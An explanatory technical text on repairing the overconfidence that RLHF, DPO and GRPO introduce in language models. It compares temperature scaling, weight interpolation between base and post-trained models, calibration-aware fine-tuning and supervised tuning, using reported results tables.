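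Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, surprisingly effective for calibrating image and document classifiers. In a quick experiment on one RLHF model, Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. They caution that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

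A temperature restores calibration when training has sharpened the probabilities in roughly the way the temperature flattens them. If RLHF raised all of a base model's probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaled them, it would turn 86/14 into 99/1, and T = 2.5 would reverse that exactly. Real training doesn't follow this rule, but it can come close. For the patient with abdominal pain, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 was 97.5% appendicitis, 2.4% kidney stone and 0.1% bowel infection. T = 4.5 turns this into about 60/27/13, close to the true 60/30/10.

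Dividing the logits by a temperature T never changes their order. If training had made the model's probability for bowel infection higher than for kidney stone, it would stay higher at every temperature. The top answer also stays the same, so greedy accuracy can't improve.

A single temperature also cannot correct errors that differ between tasks. Suppose a model gives 99% to its chosen option on two-option questions about geography and law, but is right 95% of the time in geography and 70% in law. Matching confidence to accuracy requires T ≈ 1.6 for geography and T ≈ 5.4 for law. At T = 2.5, confidence is 86% in both subjects, which is 9 points too low for geography and 16 too high for law. With equal numbers of questions, a confidence of 82.5% would give a pooled ECE of zero, even though it would be off by 12.5 points in each subject.

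### Fitting the temperature without many labels

Developers usually choose T by minimising the log loss on questions with known answers. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tried this on Llama-2-Chat 70B with only five labelled questions per task, and it made calibration worse on some tasks. A model that is right 70% of the time gets all five questions right 17% of the time, and the log loss is then lowest as T approaches zero, which makes the model completely certain of its answers. Using T = 2.5 for every task was a strong baseline, although the best temperature can differ greatly between tasks.

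Their alternative uses the base model as the reference. They prompt the base model with four solved questions and a fifth to answer, then choose the T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This was the only method they tested that improved calibration on every task.

In another of their experiments, overconfidence from one narrow task spread to unrelated questions, which may explain why a single temperature works as well as it does. They trained Llama-1 7B on a trivial task, picking the option that contains a given word, and then tested it on MMLU exam questions. When the training affected only the format of the reply, calibration on MMLU stayed close to the base model's. When it affected the choice of option, the model became overconfident on MMLU, most severely with DPO.

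Matching the base model is harder where the two models disagree. If the post-trained model gives option A 99% and the base model prefers B, no temperature can reverse the preference. The closest match is an even split, so such questions push the fitted temperature towards infinity. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *SupportCal* that an earlier method excluded these questions for this reason. They found that including a moderate share of them can improve calibration, but that the benefit shrinks as the share approaches 100%. *SupportCal* therefore weights each disagreement according to support from the base model and corroboration from other pre-trained models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model, and aims to correct changes in both the process that leads to an answer and the final confidence.

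For models that reason before answering, rescaling the final token's probability may achieve little. Yaldiz and colleagues applied two rescaling methods to GRPO-trained models: Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the logit, and isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls as confidence rises. They found that both methods lowered ECE, and that combining them with their proposed calibration loss usually gave the best results. But the decision token's probability was already above 99% in nearly all responses before GRPO. If almost every answer has the same confidence, a rescaling method can do little more than replace that value with the average accuracy, which lowers ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones.

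### Mixing the weights of two models

A developer who has the weights of both the base model and its post-trained version can also combine them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compute

new weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × post-trained weight

for every weight in the network, so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the post-trained one. Their main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, with nearly the same outcome. The procedure involves no training and doesn't need a GPU.

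The full results cover seven models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU-Pro is an exam with up to ten options per question, MATH here includes only the hardest problems in that benchmark, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

| λ | MMLU-Pro (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | MATH (%) | IFEval (%) |
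|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 38.8 | 40.7 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.311 | 46.8 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 52.9 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 55.1 | 76.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 55.8 | 77.1 |

Hu and colleagues claim that some mixtures beat both parents. On MMLU-Pro accuracy, every mixture they tested from λ = 0.1 to 0.7 did, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of λ. The advantage over the post-trained parent grew with model size, to more than four points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models.

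The claim does not extend to calibration or to the skills that post-training adds. ECE rises almost linearly with λ, and at λ = 0.4 it is still nine times the base model's. The same mixture scores 17 points lower on MATH and 36 points lower on IFEval than the post-trained model, so few developers would want it as an assistant.

A light mixture can lower benchmark scores much less. At λ = 0.9, Gemma-3 12B lost only about one point each on MATH and IFEval, and recovered about a fifth of the lost calibration. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same λ cut the ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.191 to 0.064 at the same accuracy, but its IFEval score fell from 73% to 39%. The drop in benchmark scores evidently has to be measured for each model.

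Interpolation can change which answers a model prefers, so it may restore more than calibrated confidence. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained one. Mixtures also offered better combinations of quality and variety on open-ended prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the weights into a narrow region where the model is extremely confident, and that mixing moves them back towards a flatter one. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why a mixture should be more accurate than both of the models it combines.

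Mixing also weakens the effects of safety training. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3 12B fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at λ = 0.9, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1. Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download, but in their own results all nine Qwen mixtures scored slightly below the base model's 60.3. The base model is also a less relevant comparison for a company that would be replacing the post-trained model in its product.

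### Fine-tuning an aligned model on known answers

Many developers release only the final model, which rules out interpolation. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the final model instead. They attribute its overconfidence to preference collapse, which they think extends from the responses compared in preference training to the options in multiple-choice questions.

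Calibration alone would be a poor goal for the fine-tuning, because a model that gives 25% to each of four options can have an ECE of zero. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in the *calibratable* regime, where they could become calibrated without losing accuracy. More accurate models are in the *non-calibratable* regime, where some calibration error must remain.

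They also prove that for any accuracy a, there is a model with that accuracy whose ECE is at most

2 × |a* − a|

where a* is the target's accuracy. If a* is 60% and a is 55%, the bound is 0.10. It applies to classwise ECE, which averages the gap over all the options and not just the chosen one. Because the theorem only says that such a model exists, it puts no limit on the error of a particular model. One that is right 55% of the time and always certain would have a classwise ECE of about 0.225.

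The boundary between the regimes is less fundamental than the name "non-calibratable" suggests, and is better understood as a limit on what a particular architecture and training method can reach. Suppose a model is right on 85% of the questions it answers with 95% confidence. Lowering that confidence to 85% removes the gap without changing any answers. A model flexible enough to make every such adjustment could combine any attainable accuracy with zero calibration error, so no model would lie above the threshold. Xiao and colleagues say that the threshold depends on the architecture and training method, but leave open how to find it.

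For models below the threshold, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) minimises

−log π(correct letter | question)

This is the ordinary supervised loss. Adding an explicit calibration term made little difference, so the reported version has none. The regularised version, RCFT, also trains the model to predict the question text, which raises accuracy, and it includes a calibration penalty. To compute the penalty, the algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's top confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. If the model is right on 70% of the questions in a bin, 0.7 becomes the target for its top option on all of them. The algorithm divides the remaining probability among the other options according to the model's current confidence in each. The penalty is the squared difference between targets and confidences, and the algorithm updates the bins during training.

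Xiao and colleagues chose four poorly calibrated models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 3,000 questions from three datasets, then tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The ECE in the table covers only the chosen answer.

| Model | Method | ECE, same datasets | ECE, ARC | Accuracy, same datasets (%) | Accuracy, ARC (%) |
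|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | Before | 0.195 | 0.121 | 62.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | Temperature | 0.113 | 0.068 | 62.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | CFT | 0.024 | 0.069 | 64.1 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | RCFT | 0.090 | 0.081 | 83.4 | 79.9 |
| Vicuna | Before | 0.142 | 0.085 | 43.4 | 52.3 |
| Vicuna | Temperature | 0.060 | 0.022 | 43.4 | 52.3 |
| Vicuna | CFT | 0.038 | 0.033 | 44.8 | 61.7 |
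| Vicuna | RCFT | 0.047 | 0.067 | 60.2 | 60.4 |

On the familiar datasets, CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. On ARC, it was clearly better than temperature scaling for two models, about equal for one and worse for Vicuna. Temperature scaling had lower classwise ECE than CFT for all four models on the familiar datasets. CFT therefore corrected the confidence in the top answer but was less successful with the probabilities of the other options, which matter to anyone who wants the whole distribution.

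RCFT raised Llama-3.1-Tulu's accuracy by 21 points on the familiar datasets, but the model was no more accurate on ARC than after CFT. The other three models show the same pattern. This would happen if the training questions closely resembled the test questions. If that is the cause, these models are weak evidence that high accuracy itself makes calibration impossible.

CFT did not seem to harm the models as assistants. When GPT-4 compared their replies with those of the original models, the CFT models won between 46% and 62% of the comparisons. All the calibration tests used multiple-choice questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also adapts the model itself, using the ordinary task loss plus an entropy term that counters overconfidence.

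### Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, each starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They ran each method for 1,600 training steps on the same questions from seven benchmarks. For the four classification tasks, the supervised model learned from the datasets' labels. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia, it learned from its own correct answers, found by sampling until an answer passed an automatic check.

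Training the model on its own solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training it on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy to 83.1%, perhaps because their style was so different from the model's.

Confidence is again the probability the model assigns to its chosen label or, for mathematics and trivia, to "Yes" when it judges whether its own answer is correct. All three methods also trained the model to make this judgement, using a mixture of right and wrong answers. The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks.

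| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised tuning nearly eliminated the calibration error and separated right answers from wrong ones better. ECE also fell under both GRPO and DPO, largely because accuracy rose, although Xie and colleagues write that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. AUROC stayed flat under GRPO and dropped under DPO. The DPO run was a weak test on mathematics and trivia because the rejected response in every pair for those tasks was an empty string, which taught the model nothing about plausible errors.

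Xie and colleagues sorted each model's trivia answers into ten equal groups by confidence, which gives more detail than the averages. The third to seventh groups, in the middle of the range, are shown here.

| Group | Supervised: confidence (%) | Supervised: accuracy (%) | GRPO: confidence (%) | GRPO: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 15 | 0 | 17 |
| 4 | 31 | 23 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 46 | 44 | 1 | 44 |
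| 6 | 64 | 64 | 96 | 67 |
| 7 | 78 | 81 | 100 | 79 |

After GRPO, confidence jumped from 1% to 96% as accuracy passed 50%. A 0/1 reward for a yes-or-no judgement should produce this jump, because the optimal policy always gives the likelier judgement. In the starting model, the jump came too early, between groups with accuracies of 24% and 34%. GRPO moved it to 50%, the right place for its reward, and training with the log loss replaced it with a gradual rise.

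A gradual rise helps a program decide when to look something up. With the starting model, raising the confidence threshold for a search from 10% to 90% increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the program searched for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for all of them.

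Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been trained with reinforcement learning (RL), ending with GRPO. The experiment therefore shows that supervised tuning can repair calibration after RL, but it doesn't measure how much RL harmed the base model's calibration. The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so calibration might improve less on unfamiliar tasks.

### Repairing confidence and recovering answers

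The methods differ in what they need and in what they give back.

| Method | Data | Access | Accuracy | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled questions, or a base model as reference | Token probabilities | Same top answer | Rescales confidence |
| Weight interpolation | None, except to choose λ | Weights of both models | Higher on some exams, lower on instructions and mathematics | Confidence and the order of answers |
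| CFT | 3,000 labelled questions | Weights of the final model | Slightly higher | Probabilities of the options |
| Supervised tuning after RL | 5,000 examples per task | Weights of the final model | Higher on average | Label probabilities and judgements of its own answers |

Sampling at a high temperature makes rare answers appear more often, but in a long solution it also makes every rare wrong step more likely. That may be why raising the temperature did not restore the base model's pass@k in the tests by Yue and colleagues.

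Interpolation has the best chance of recovering lost answers, because it draws on weights that still produce them. The SimBench result suggests this, but Hu and colleagues did not measure pass@k. Supervised tuning on a model's own correct solutions is unlikely to recover them, since it can only reinforce what the model still samples. It might teach a model to give "Yes" a probability of 60% after answering "appendicitis", but the model would still never answer "kidney stone".

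People who use a commercial model through an API can't make most of these repairs because they don't have the weights. Some services don't return token probabilities either, which rules out even temperature scaling.
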